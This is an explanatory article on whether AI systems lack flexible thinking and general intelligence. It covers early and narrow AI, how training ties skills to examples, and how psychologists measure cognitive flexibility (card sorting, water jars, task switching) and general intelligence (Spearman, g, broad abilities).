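# Flexible thinking and general intelligence: what they mean, how they are tested, and whether AI systems lack them

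## What narrow AI is, and which abilities it is said to lack

Narrow artificial intelligence is software built or trained for one task or a family of closely related tasks, such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. Critics often say that such systems, however well they perform, lack two abilities that people have. These are flexible thinking, roughly the ability to change approach when the situation calls for it, and general intelligence, roughly the ability to handle many kinds of mental task, including new ones.

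General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can attempt many kinds of task without being retrained for each one. A criticism that applies to a chess program may not apply to them. Judging the claim that AI lacks flexible thinking therefore requires knowing which kind of system is meant and how it acquired its skill.

### Early AI aimed at generality

Goertzel (2023) writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that the founders of AI research in the 1950s and 1960s mostly wanted to build machines with something like human general intelligence. He adds that until very recently, every AI system in practical use was plainly narrow.

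The best-known early attempt at a general-purpose program was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1957 and described in Computers and Automation (1959). Their previous program, the Logic Theorist, could prove theorems, but its methods suited only symbolic logic. With GPS, they tried to separate the problem-solving method from the subject of the problems.

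The method was means-ends analysis, which people use daily. Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrate it with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between the parent's current situation and the goal is distance. A car changes distance, but the car won't start because it needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent can telephone the shop to ask for one. GPS followed the same procedure on formal problems. It compared the current expression with the goal expression, picked out the most important difference, looked up an operation that affects that kind of difference, and applied it. If the operation did not fit the expression, GPS took on the smaller problem of making it fit.

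Its three makers called the program general because this loop could work on different subjects. They applied it to symbolic logic and to trigonometric identities, where it used 33 goals and subgoals to prove that (tan + cot) × sin × cos = 1. Before the loop could work on logic, they had to supply the form of the expressions, twelve operations for transforming them, a list of the ways in which two expressions can differ, a ranking of those differences by importance, and a table showing which operation affects which difference. For trigonometry they had to define new expressions and operations, though most of the list of differences carried over. The method was general, but people had to put each subject into a form it could handle, whereas someone who takes up a new subject does much of that work alone.

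The successes that made AI famous came from specialised systems. In 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes Deep Blue as perhaps the best example of how specialisation made progress manageable. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. None of these systems' skills extended to other tasks. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates AlphaGo as superhuman at Go and not competent at any other task.

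Meanwhile, the old ambition got a new name, "artificial general intelligence". According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. "Narrow AI" came into use as the opposite term.

### How training ties a skill to its examples

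Deep Blue was narrow because its engineers wrote it for chess. AlphaGo and AlphaFold are narrow because they learned from examples. The second reason matters more today because nearly all current systems learn this way.

The technique is deep learning, which trains a neural network made of layers of simple units. The connections between units have strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the basic cycle, in which the network processes an example and, when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. AlphaGo's training began with games between human experts. The network receives a position from one of these games and proposes a move. The algorithm compares this move with the one the expert played, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the expert's move more likely.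 After millions of repetitions, the network proposes good moves even in positions it was not trained on.

However, those new positions still resemble the old ones. A system's training distribution is the range of situations its examples come from, and training sets the weights using only those examples. Suppose that every photograph of a cow in a training set also shows grass, and that no other photograph does. A network that has learned to detect cows and one that has learned to detect grass will both make no mistakes on that set, so the training examples don't favor the cow detector. The networks' answers will differ only on photographs that break this pattern, such as one of a cow on a beach.

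More training of the same kind does not help with this. AlphaGo Zero, which succeeded AlphaGo in 2017, learned without any human games, by playing against itself. According to its developers' figures, reported in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019), it took 4.9 million games over three days to reach the strength of the version that had played Lee Sedol. It went on to beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, but it had trained only on Go. A later program, AlphaZero, also plays chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) still classes it as narrow, because its skill came from millions of games of self-play and not from carrying over what it had learned in one game to another. This kind of training gives reason to expect that a system will do poorly when its game changes, but experimenters have to measure how poorly.

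### General-purpose models and the software around them

General-purpose models go through the same cycle of mistakes and adjustments, on a far wider range of examples. Most of them are language models. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a language model as essentially a machine for continuing text. It takes in some text and repeatedly produces a likely next piece. In pre-training, developers train the model on an immense quantity of material from across the internet. In post-training, they refine it, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer, or answers in mathematics and programming that a computer can check. Since questions, instructions and computer programs are all text, a single model can attempt a translation, a legal summary or a piece of code. It can also pick up a task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights.

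This breadth makes the models hard to judge. AlphaGo is known to have practised Go, but when a language model gives a good answer, an outsider usually cannot check whether it worked out something new or drew on something very similar in its training documents. Its skill certainly still depends on the training distribution to some degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that leading systems did worse in languages that are less common in their training data, and struggled with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. The report's evidence stops at December 2025, and the strongest models have improved a great deal since.

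A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The safety report gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without this training answered "a sugar cube" and justified it for every line. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, compared them with the riddle, and settled on the coffee bean. Reasoning models matter so much to the question of flexibility because writing out the steps lets them abandon a first idea before they answer.

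An agent is a model that acts repeatedly in an environment and sees the result of each action. It might edit a program, run it, read the error message and edit again. The model cannot do this alone, since all it produces is text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions, and also decides what the model sees, which tools it may use and what it may keep in memory. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word to the stable: the model is a strong horse with no direction of its own, the task is the cart, and the harness is the set of straps between them. (Programmers also use "harness" for the software that puts a model through a test and grades it, which is a separate thing.)

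On a long task, a model can use only as much of its earlier work as the harness shows it, so the same model can score very differently with different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the model scored at best 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including the harness, because that is what people actually use. They admit that this has an odd result, rather like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. This problem may have no clean solution, but a score means little unless the testers also describe the harness.

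The line between narrow and general-purpose systems is not sharp. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind sorted AI systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general. The version of their table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaFold as narrow, with the first two at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults and AlphaFold above all humans. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set out five degrees of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they objected to Morris and colleagues treating generality as an either-or property. AlphaFold 3, a newer version of AlphaFold, is hard to classify. The international safety report counts it as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to other tasks, such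 as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules bind to them. But all of those tasks concern molecules, and a system that can only do such tasks is narrow in the ordinary sense of the word.

### Two abilities that can come apart

Flexible thinking, which psychologists call cognitive flexibility, is the ability to change one's rule, strategy or point of view when the situation calls for it. Suppose a man drives to work over the same bridge every day, and one Monday he finds it closed for the month. If he is flexible, he takes another road from Tuesday on, whereas an inflexible driver heads for the bridge again on Tuesday even though he knows it is closed.

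People show general intelligence by handling many different kinds of tasks. For example, a new employee at a small firm learns an unfamiliar booking system in her first week, writes a tactful letter to an angry customer, and works out why deliveries keep arriving late. These tasks have little in common, and nobody trained her for any of them.

A person can be strong in one ability and weak in the other. An experienced doctor may know a lot and reason well about most things, yet stick to a first diagnosis long after test results have ruled it out.

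Some laboratory evidence supports the separation. Psychologists study a basic form of flexibility called shifting, which *Intelligence, creativity, and cognitive control* describes as letting go of a mental set that has become irrelevant and taking up a new one. Miyake and colleagues measured it alongside inhibition (holding back a habitual response) and updating (keeping the contents of working memory current). *Binet's Error* reports that they found correlations of 0.42 to 0.63 among the three, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so the three are related but separable. Friedman and colleagues then examined which of the three are related to intelligence. *Individual differences in control of language interference in late bilinguals* reports that only updating was. Shifting was related to neither fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) nor crystallised intelligence (using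 acquired knowledge).

This evidence is limited, because a typical shifting task has people switch between judging whether a number is odd or even and whether a letter is a consonant or a vowel, while the doctor's trouble is on a larger scale and plays out over a longer time. It is still a good reason not to infer a person's flexibility from an intelligence score, and the same caution applies to machines. Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties for testing AI, and cognitive flexibility is one item within one of them. Under that scheme, a system could do well almost everywhere and still be rigid.

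### Four questions that a test can answer

The statement that AI lacks flexible thinking and general intelligence is too loose to test as it stands. It can be broken into questions that are not:

1. Does the system notice that a rule has changed? A tester lets one rule work for a while, changes it without warning, and counts how long the system goes on using the old one.
2. Does its skill survive a changed task? A tester alters a task that the system does well, perhaps so slightly that a person would adjust at once, and compares the scores before and after.
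3. Can it learn an unfamiliar task from little experience? The amount of experience is what counts here. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from nothing, but over more games than a person could play in a dozen lifetimes.
4. How many kinds of task can it do?

Changed rules and changed tasks mainly test flexibility, while unfamiliar tasks and a wide range of tasks mainly test general intelligence, though the division is rough. A system can also do well on one of these tests and badly on another. GPS could work on several subjects, but people had to describe each new one in the right form first. A language model may handle hundreds of kinds of task, but it could in principle have learned every one from its training examples, in which case its breadth would reveal little about how it learns.

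Narrow systems lack breadth by definition, since they do few kinds of task. Goertzel makes the stronger claim that after even a small change of context, people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it performs as well as it did. This claim doesn't follow from the definition, and experiments can test it.

Narrow systems still tend to fail when their task changes slightly, but in 2026 the strongest general-purpose models passed several tests that researchers had built to show that such models lacked these abilities.

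## How flexible thinking is tested in people

Several of the flexibility tests researchers give to AI models began as tests for people. In most of them, a tester lets someone settle into one way of doing a task, changes the situation so that a different way works better, and records what the person does next. In some tests the tester tells people about the change, and in others they have to discover it themselves, which affects what a bad score means.

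### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

The best-known test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Grant and Berg introduced in 1948. *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the cognitive assessment* (Nyhus and Barceló, 2009) describes the usual procedure. Four key cards on the table show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The person places each of 128 cards with the key card they think it matches. The examiner never explains what counts as a match and only tells the person after each card whether the choice was right.

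A card with two red crosses, for example, could go with the red triangle (same colour), the green stars (same number) or the yellow crosses (same shape). Most people soon work out the examiner's rule by trial and error. After ten correct cards in a row, the examiner changes the rule without warning, and the person finds out only by hearing "wrong" for a choice that was right a moment ago. The test ends when the person has completed six such runs or used all the cards.

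Kopp, Lange and Steinke (2019), in *The Reliability of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test in Clinical Practice*, define the scores that matter most. Categories completed is the number of full runs. A perseverative error happens when someone keeps using a rule after hearing that it is wrong. A set-loss error, or failure to maintain set, happens when someone drops a rule after hearing that it is right. Here is an invented run of 21 cards, using a shorter version of the test in which six correct cards complete a category:

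| Card | Examiner's rule | Person sorts by | Feedback | How it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | colour | shape | wrong | ordinary error (a first guess) |
| 2–7 | colour | colour | right | first category complete |
| 8 | shape | colour | wrong | ordinary error (nobody could have known) |
| 9–10 | shape | colour | wrong | two perseverative errors |
| 11 | shape | number | wrong | ordinary error (a new rule, but the wrong one) |
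| 12–14 | shape | shape | right | |
| 15 | shape | number | wrong | set-loss error |
| 16–21 | shape | shape | right | second category complete |

This person placed 15 cards correctly and completed two categories, with two perseverative errors and one set-loss error. Cards 9 and 10 are the sign of inflexibility. (Versions of the test differ in how they count perseverative errors, so it is risky to compare scores across them.)

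Kopp and colleagues gave a 48-card version to patients in a neurological hospital. The 128 who finished it kept to a rejected rule on 41% of the cards where they could have made that mistake, but abandoned a correct rule on only 12% of the cards where that was possible.

Neuropsychologists long took perseverative errors as a sign of damage to the frontal lobes. In 1963 Brenda Milner found more of these errors in patients whose epilepsy began in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an upper outer part of the frontal lobes, than in patients whose epilepsy began elsewhere. Later studies gave this view mixed support, according to Nyhus and Barceló's review. A 2003 meta-analysis of 42 studies confirmed that frontal damage goes with more perseverative errors. But Corcoran and Upton found even more in patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, than in patients with frontal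 damage, and Anderson and colleagues could classify only 62% of their patients correctly from the test.

People can do badly at card sorting without being inflexible. A man who has forgotten what the examiner said about the last two cards may keep sorting by colour, and his score sheet will look the same as that of a man who remembers but can't stop. Set-loss errors help somewhat, since earlier work cited in *Hemifacial Spasm and Blepharospasm* (2025) treats them as a sign of weak working memory and attention. Researchers still can't tell from an error count alone why a particular person failed, and they face the same difficulty when they give card sorting to AI models.

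### Luchins's water jars

In card sorting, anyone who sticks to the old rule hears "wrong" straight away. Old habits outside the laboratory are often harder to notice because they still work, only less well than something else would. Abraham Luchins built a test around this in 1942. The task is to measure out an exact amount of water using three unmarked jars, A, B and C. DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* lists a set of the problems, including these three:

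- With jars of 21, 127 and 3 quarts, get 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice: 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100, or B − A − 2C.
- With jars of 23, 49 and 3, get 20. The same routine works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20. But so does A − C, which is just 23 − 3.
- With jars of 28, 76 and 3, get 25. Here the routine gives 42, which is wrong, and only A − C works.

People first solve several problems like the 100-quart one, which only the long routine solves. They then get problems that can be solved either the long or the short way, and one that only the short way solves. The Einstellung effect, named after the German word Luchins used for a mental set, occurs when people miss a better or correct solution because a practised one comes to mind first. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports that in one group of college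 freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first two problems that allowed both ways were the long one. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) recounts that when the routine stopped working altogether, many people declared the problem insoluble. People given that problem without the earlier ones solved it quickly.

Luchins believed that the amount of practice made no difference beyond the first problem. He was wrong about this, as Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, showed with 81 students who solved between 0 and 40 practice problems:

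| Practice problems | Took the short way on both of the first two test problems | Solved the problem that only the short way solves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

The groups that practised had only about a dozen students each, so the individual percentages are unreliable, but the overall trend is clear. Practice also made the students faster. Those given one practice problem spent 32 seconds on it, while those given forty spent 18 seconds on the last one.

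Shulman thought the test was unfair to treat using a long method that works as inflexible. Someone who knows the routine can finish in a few seconds, and looking for a shortcut would probably take longer. Binz and Schulz (2021), in *Reconstructing the Einstellung effect*, reanalysed Luchins's data and likewise explained the effect as a rational saving of effort. This explains the middle column of the table well but the right-hand column much less well, because using a routine that gives the wrong amount of water saves no effort. More than half of the students given forty practice problems still failed there, though some may have been tired by then.

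Chess players are a clearer case because they can be highly skilled and can try hard to find something better. Bilalić and colleagues showed strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked them to find the shortest solution. One was a five-move "smothered mate", a pattern every good player knows. The other was less familiar and took three moves. All the players quickly saw the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter. Half of the International Masters found the three-move mate, as did 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, who are the weakest of the three groups but still far better than the average player.

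The experimenters then moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Every player who had missed the three-move mate now found it, so the familiar idea, rather than the difficulty of the position, had kept them from seeing it earlier.

To measure the size of the effect, the experimenters also gave the changed position to weaker players. Among players three standard deviations weaker than the International Masters, 63% found the three-move mate, about the same share as among the International Masters whose position still allowed the familiar solution. The other groups showed a similar gap. The familiar solution was therefore a very large handicap, since a player almost never loses to someone three standard deviations weaker.

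Eye-tracking suggested that the handicap arises because the familiar solution biases attention towards whatever supports it. Another group of Candidate Masters believed they were searching for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate. Sheridan and Reingold (2013) also recorded eye movements, in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, and reached the same explanation. A person's sincere report of having considered other options is therefore poor evidence that they did.

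This mechanism may not explain every case. In a different task, *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* (2022) found that people could detect the alternative but were unwilling to explore it. People can therefore stick to an old method either because they don't see a better one or because they are unwilling to try it.

### Switching between tasks that people already know

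Participants in task-switching experiments know both tasks in advance and always know which one to do, so they don't have to discover what to do. Researchers measure how much switching slows them down.

*Multitasking*, a 2018 editorial, describes the standard design. Coloured shapes appear one at a time, and the participant judges either the colour or the shape. In single-task blocks, the participant judges only colour or only shape. In mixed blocks, the participant does both tasks, either in a fixed order (colour, colour, shape, shape and so on) or in a random order with a cue on each trial. The switch cost is how much longer people take in mixed blocks when the task changes from the previous trial than when it repeats. The mixing cost is how much longer they take on repeated trials in mixed blocks than on trials in single-task blocks.

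Suppose that a woman averages 600 milliseconds per answer in single-task blocks. In a mixed block, her times are as follows:

| Trial | Task | Type | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | colour | neither (nothing came before) | not used |
| 2 | colour | repeat | 840 |
| 3 | shape | switch | 1,190 |
| 4 | shape | repeat | 860 |
| 5 | colour | switch | 1,230 |
| 6 | colour | repeat | 850 |
| 7 | shape | switch | 1,180 |
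| 8 | shape | repeat | 850 |

Her switch trials average 1,200 ms and her repeat trials 850 ms, so her switch cost is 350 ms. Her mixing cost is 850 − 600 = 250 ms. Both costs are realistic. Across four pairs of tasks, *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (2021) measured switch costs of 322 to 381 ms and mixing costs of 220 to 490 ms.

Early experimenters compared blocks in which the task alternated every time with single-task blocks. For this woman, they would have calculated 1,200 − 600 = 600 ms and attributed all of it to switching. The two costs need to be separated because they behave differently. *Beyond Feature Binding* (2012) cites a study by Kray and Lindenberger in which old age strongly affected the mixing cost but not the switch cost. *The Random Soldier Kinematogram* (2026) gives a common explanation, that the mixing cost reflects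 the continuing effort of keeping several sets of instructions ready, whether or not a switch comes next.

A large switch cost is also a much milder problem than a long series of perseverative errors. The woman in the example takes a third of a second longer each time she switches but still answers correctly, while someone who keeps sorting by colour for twenty cards has not switched at all.

### Children who hear the new rule and ignore it

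Young children fail to switch to a new rule even when they are told what it is. Psychologists test this with the Dimensional Change Card Sort. In the version that *Evaluation of a differentiation model of preschoolers' executive functions* (2015) describes, a child sorts cards showing red rabbits and blue boats into two boxes, one marked with a blue rabbit and the other with a red boat. In the colour game, a red rabbit goes in the box marked with the red boat. After several cards, the tester announces the shape game, in which a red rabbit goes in the box marked with the blue rabbit. The tester repeats the current rule before every card.

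Children usually sort six cards under each rule and need five correct to pass. Those who pass both go on to a harder stage, which *The Influence of Connectedness to Nature on Young Children’s Creative Personality* (2026) describes. They sort by colour if the card has a black border and by shape if it doesn't, and need nine correct out of twelve to pass.

Nearly all three-year-olds can play the first game, whichever game that is, but most keep playing it after the rule changes. In *Development of reference assignment in children* (2014), every child sorted all the cards correctly by the first rule, but only 5 of 20 three-year-olds switched to the second, compared with 16 of 24 five-year-olds. After the change, 93% of the children sorted either all the cards correctly or all of them incorrectly.

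Three-year-olds on this test can apply either rule if it comes first, but the habit of using that rule can last for weeks. In *Stuck in the moment*, Garcia and Dick (2013) brought preschoolers back after a week or a month and gave them the second rule again. 70% still sorted by the first rule, even after a month. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the children hear the new rule before each card.

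### How far to trust one person's score

Age groups differ so much on the children's test that even an imprecise test can detect the difference, but ranking individual adults requires more precision. A test's reliability is how consistently it ranks the same people, on a scale from 0 (pure chance) to 1 (perfect consistency). Kopp and colleagues quote an influential textbook that sets 0.90 as the bare minimum for decisions about individuals.

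The test-retest reliability of card sorting falls far below this in healthy people. The largest study that Kopp and colleagues found, with 142 volunteers, gave 0.56 for categories completed, 0.64 for perseverative errors and 0.46 for other errors. *Hot and Cool Executive Functions in Middle Childhood* (2026) cites a recent meta-analysis in which most values lay between 0.3 and 0.7. At those levels, a person who scores as more rigid than someone else may well score as less rigid when both are retested.

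Kopp and colleagues defend the test by pointing out that reliability depends on who takes it:

reliability = 1 − (variance from measurement error ÷ total variance of the scores)

If the error variance is 10, reliability is 0.5 when the total variance is 20 and 0.9 when it is 100. Healthy volunteers tend to get similar scores, so even small errors can change their ranking, whereas neurological patients' scores vary widely. Kopp and colleagues found that reliability in their own patients was 0.92 for perseverative errors and 0.94 for categories completed, but only 0.69 for set-loss errors.

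However, they had also changed the method by comparing two halves of a single sitting, whereas the studies of healthy people compared two sittings. The same group later applied the split-half method to a computerised version. *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (Steinke, Kopp and Lange, 2021) reports reliability values above 0.90 for 375 young volunteers, including for set-loss errors. This supports the test's reliability, but it also means that the greater variety among patients cannot fully explain the difference, and that something also changes between one sitting and the next.

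Part of the change is probably in the test itself. Kopp and colleagues note that its demands may change drastically once people have worked out the three rules. Someone who already knows that the examiner will switch rules no longer faces an unannounced change. The split-half figures support using the test to describe how a patient is doing today, but they give much less support to treating the score as a measure of a lasting trait.

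Switching and mixing costs are sensitive to random error because each is one average time minus another. The subtraction removes the person's general speed, which is fairly stable, but leaves the random error of both averages in the result. In *Is Cognitive Flexibility Equivalent to Shifting?* (2024), Ionescu, Goldstone and colleagues describe the reliability of these costs as moderate.

### One ability or several

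Researchers also disagree about what these tests measure. The most influential view, which Miyake and colleagues set out in 2000, is that they measure shifting. Shifting, like inhibition and updating, is an executive function, one of the mental processes that control goal-directed thought. *Task-specific theta enhancement and domain-general alpha/beta suppression as oscillatory signatures* (October 2026) still builds on this model but describes it as contested. *A Novel Approach to Measuring an Old Construct* (2024) objects that researchers' definitions of flexibility depend heavily on the tasks they happen to use. Another 2024 review, *Measuring cognitive flexibility*, finds four conceptions of flexibility in the literature: an ability, a property of cognitive states, a personality trait and a component of creativity.

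Ionescu and colleagues put the matter to a test. If one ability lies behind flexible behaviour in general, people who are good at one flexible task should tend to be good at others. They gave 221 students in Romania and the United States four online tasks:

- a task-switching test with circles and triangles;
- word puzzles in which the student finds a fourth word that links three others;
- ambiguous pictures, such as a drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces;
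- sums with a hidden shortcut, such as 5 + 6 + 7 + 13 + 14 + 15, which regroups into three twenties.

Few of the scores were correlated, and those correlations were small. The clearest link between any of the tasks was general speed at the word puzzles and the sums. Ionescu and colleagues concluded that shifting does not account for flexibility in all these areas. They prefer to see flexibility as a property of the whole cognitive system, which appears when several processes (shifting, inhibition, keeping a goal in mind, noticing errors) work well together and the person knows enough to have alternatives.

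The result is suggestive, but unreliable tests would have produced weak correlations anyway. The observed correlation is approximately the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.5 would have a correlation of about 0.5 even if they measured the same thing, and a true correlation of 0.4 would shrink to 0.2. It is also debatable whether all four tasks measure flexibility, since a large vocabulary helps with word puzzles. Ionescu and colleagues call the study exploratory and ask for replications.

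Other evidence suggests that the causes of rigidity vary. Crooks and McNeil found that more practice made students more rigid with the water jars, but they mention a study of the children's card sort in which the number of cards sorted before the rule changed had no effect. Shulman also reviews several early experiments in which people kept using the jar routine longer when they were under stress or time pressure, though they had presumably not lost an ability.

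Some of the disagreement is about how to define mental flexibility. *Outlining a novel psychometric model of mental flexibility and affect dynamics* (Borghesi and colleagues, 2023) proposed a single concept of it. A 2025 commentary objected that the paper variously called mental flexibility a property, a mechanism and an ability. The commentary argued that an ability is something stable that a person has, while a property of the system's functioning need not be. In their *Response* (2025), Borghesi and colleagues replied that property, mechanism and ability are connected levels of description, as they are for intelligence. They added that low correlations between different methods of measurement are common in psychology.

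The last point is fair, and flexibility may still be a single ability. If it is one stable ability, people who do well at card sorting should also tend to notice when their usual method fails in algebra or chess. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect this, so a tester who wants to know whether someone is flexible in algebra should test them on algebra rather than rely on a card-sorting score.

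## How general intelligence is measured in people

Scores on different flexibility tests have little to do with one another, but scores on most other mental tests are related. People who know a lot of words also tend to be better than average at arithmetic, remembering lists and imagining how a shape would look from another side. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a finding psychologists call the positive manifold. The average correlation across a wide range of tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. General intelligence, as psychologists measure it, is a summary of these correlations.

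### Spearman's schoolchildren

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well on one measure of ability tended to do well on others. At a village school, he tested how finely children could tell apart tones, lights and weights, and three people graded the same children's intelligence. All nine correlations between the senses and the grades were positive, with an average of 0.38. Among 22 children taking music lessons at a preparatory school, those who could hear smaller differences in pitch also did better in classics (a correlation of 0.66), French (0.65), English (0.54) and mathematics (0.45). Musical talent correlated more strongly with mathematics (0.51) than with telling tones apart (0.40).

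Spearman knew that unreliable measurements make correlations look weaker than they are. To correct for this, he divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. He tested the correction by having a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, because neither was a perfect shot. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, so the corrected correlation was 0.52 ÷ √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1. This is the correct value, since both had aimed at the same bands.

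When Spearman applied the correction to the village school, what the intelligence grades had in common correlated at 1.01 with what the sensory tests had in common. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the figure is imprecise, and the samples were small. Spearman nevertheless concluded that all intellectual activities draw on one "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Psychologists still disagree about whether it is one function or a group. Spearman himself became more definite, and by 1927 he had proposed that a general factor, g, gives rise to the scores (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022, *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*).

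### Turning correlations into one factor

The simplest way to extract a general factor is to find the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from person to person. For example, a large group of people might take four tests that all correlate with one another at 0.5. Rescaling the scores so that each test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 makes the total variance 4. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, and because the four tests are interchangeable here, each gets a weight of ½.

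The variance of the weighted sum is ¼ of the sum of all the entries in the correlation matrix, which is the table of every test's correlation with every test, including itself. That table has four 1s on the diagonal and twelve 0.5s elsewhere:

variance = ¼ × (4 + 12 × 0.5) = 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5

Mathematicians call this number the first eigenvalue of the matrix, and the weighted sum is the first principal component. It accounts for 2.5 ÷ 4 = 62.5% of the total variance. If the tests correlated at 0.3 instead, the eigenvalue would be 1.9 and the share 47.5%. If they did not correlate at all, each component would still account for 25%, so interpreting the share requires knowing the number of tests. With twelve tests that all correlate at 0.3, the first component's share is 36%.

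In people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). The example with correlations of 0.3 falls in this range even though real tests correlate more strongly, because real batteries usually have more than four tests, which lowers the first component's share.

Many psychologists use factor analysis, a related method that tries to separate what the tests share from what is unique to each. If g is all that two tests share, their correlation equals the product of their correlations with g. Four tests that all correlate with each other at 0.5 must then each correlate with g at √0.5, or about 0.71, and g accounts for half of the variance in each. The product rule also implies that a school subject that correlates strongly with one test should correlate strongly with the others. Spearman's data from a preparatory school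 fit this pattern quite well. Classics had the highest correlation with both pitch and music, followed by French, then English and mathematics, which tied for music.

If all the correlations between tests are positive, the first component must give every test a positive weight. Those weights are therefore not additional evidence for g beyond the empirical finding that the correlations are positive. Better evidence that g is not an accident of which tests were chosen comes from a study Krakauer cites, in which the g factors from independently constructed batteries correlated at more than 0.95.

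### Broad abilities below g

One factor does not fully describe the correlations, as Spearman saw in his own data. He calculated that what two Latin exercises had in common correlated at 0.86 with what two French exercises had in common. The square of 0.86 is 0.74, so about a quarter of the variance in what each pair had in common was not shared with the other pair.

Later psychologists found such clusters in many kinds of test. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid from crystallised intelligence. A chemist uses crystallised intelligence to recall the boiling point of ethanol, but needs a good deal of fluid intelligence to explain an unexpected result.

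The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, now the standard map of human abilities, puts g at the top, about 16 broad abilities below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Ilić and Gignac single out seven broad abilities as the ones that researchers study most:

| Broad ability | What it covers | A typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | Raven's matrices |
| Comprehension-knowledge (crystallised intelligence) | knowledge that a culture values | defining words |
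| Visual processing | thinking with shapes and patterns | rotating a shape in the mind |
| Quantitative knowledge | mathematical facts and procedures | arithmetic |
| Short-term memory | holding a little information for up to a minute | repeating digits in order |
| Processing speed | doing easy things quickly | comparing two figures after a very brief glimpse |
| Reading and writing | understanding and producing text | answering questions about a passage |

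Raven's Progressive Matrices is the best-known test of fluid reasoning. Each item is a grid of figures with one missing, and the person chooses the missing figure from several options. Here is an invented item of the same type:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| circle, one dot | square, two dots | triangle, three dots |
| square, one dot | triangle, two dots | circle, three dots |
| triangle, one dot | circle, two dots | ? |

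The number of dots depends on the column, so the missing figure has three. Each row contains one circle, one square and one triangle, and the bottom row still lacks a square, so the answer is a square with three dots. The top row alone would also fit a rule in which the number of dots depends on the shape, with one for a circle, two for a square and three for a triangle. The second row rules this out, because its square has one dot. A good set of options would include a square with two dots, to catch anyone who looked only at the top row and kept to that rule.

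The item requires almost no vocabulary or schooling, but it is meant for people who are new to this kind of puzzle. Somebody who has practised hundreds of such grids already knows which kinds of rule to look for, so the item is a weaker test of their fluid reasoning.

Tucker-Drob and Salthouse (2009) combined 38 studies with 8,813 people aged 17 to 97 and mapped 16 mental tests, placing those that correlate strongly close together. Tests of fluid reasoning, one of the broad abilities, were at the centre of the map for young, middle-aged and old adults. This is why researchers who have time for only one test often use a matrix test as a stand-in for g.

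### What g predicts and what it leaves out

People with higher g tend to do better at school and at work, and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* also links g to income, health and longevity. Many individuals depart from these patterns. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) notes that considering the broad abilities as well as g improves long-term forecasts. For example, two applicants with equal g may suit different jobs if one is much better with words and the other with shapes.

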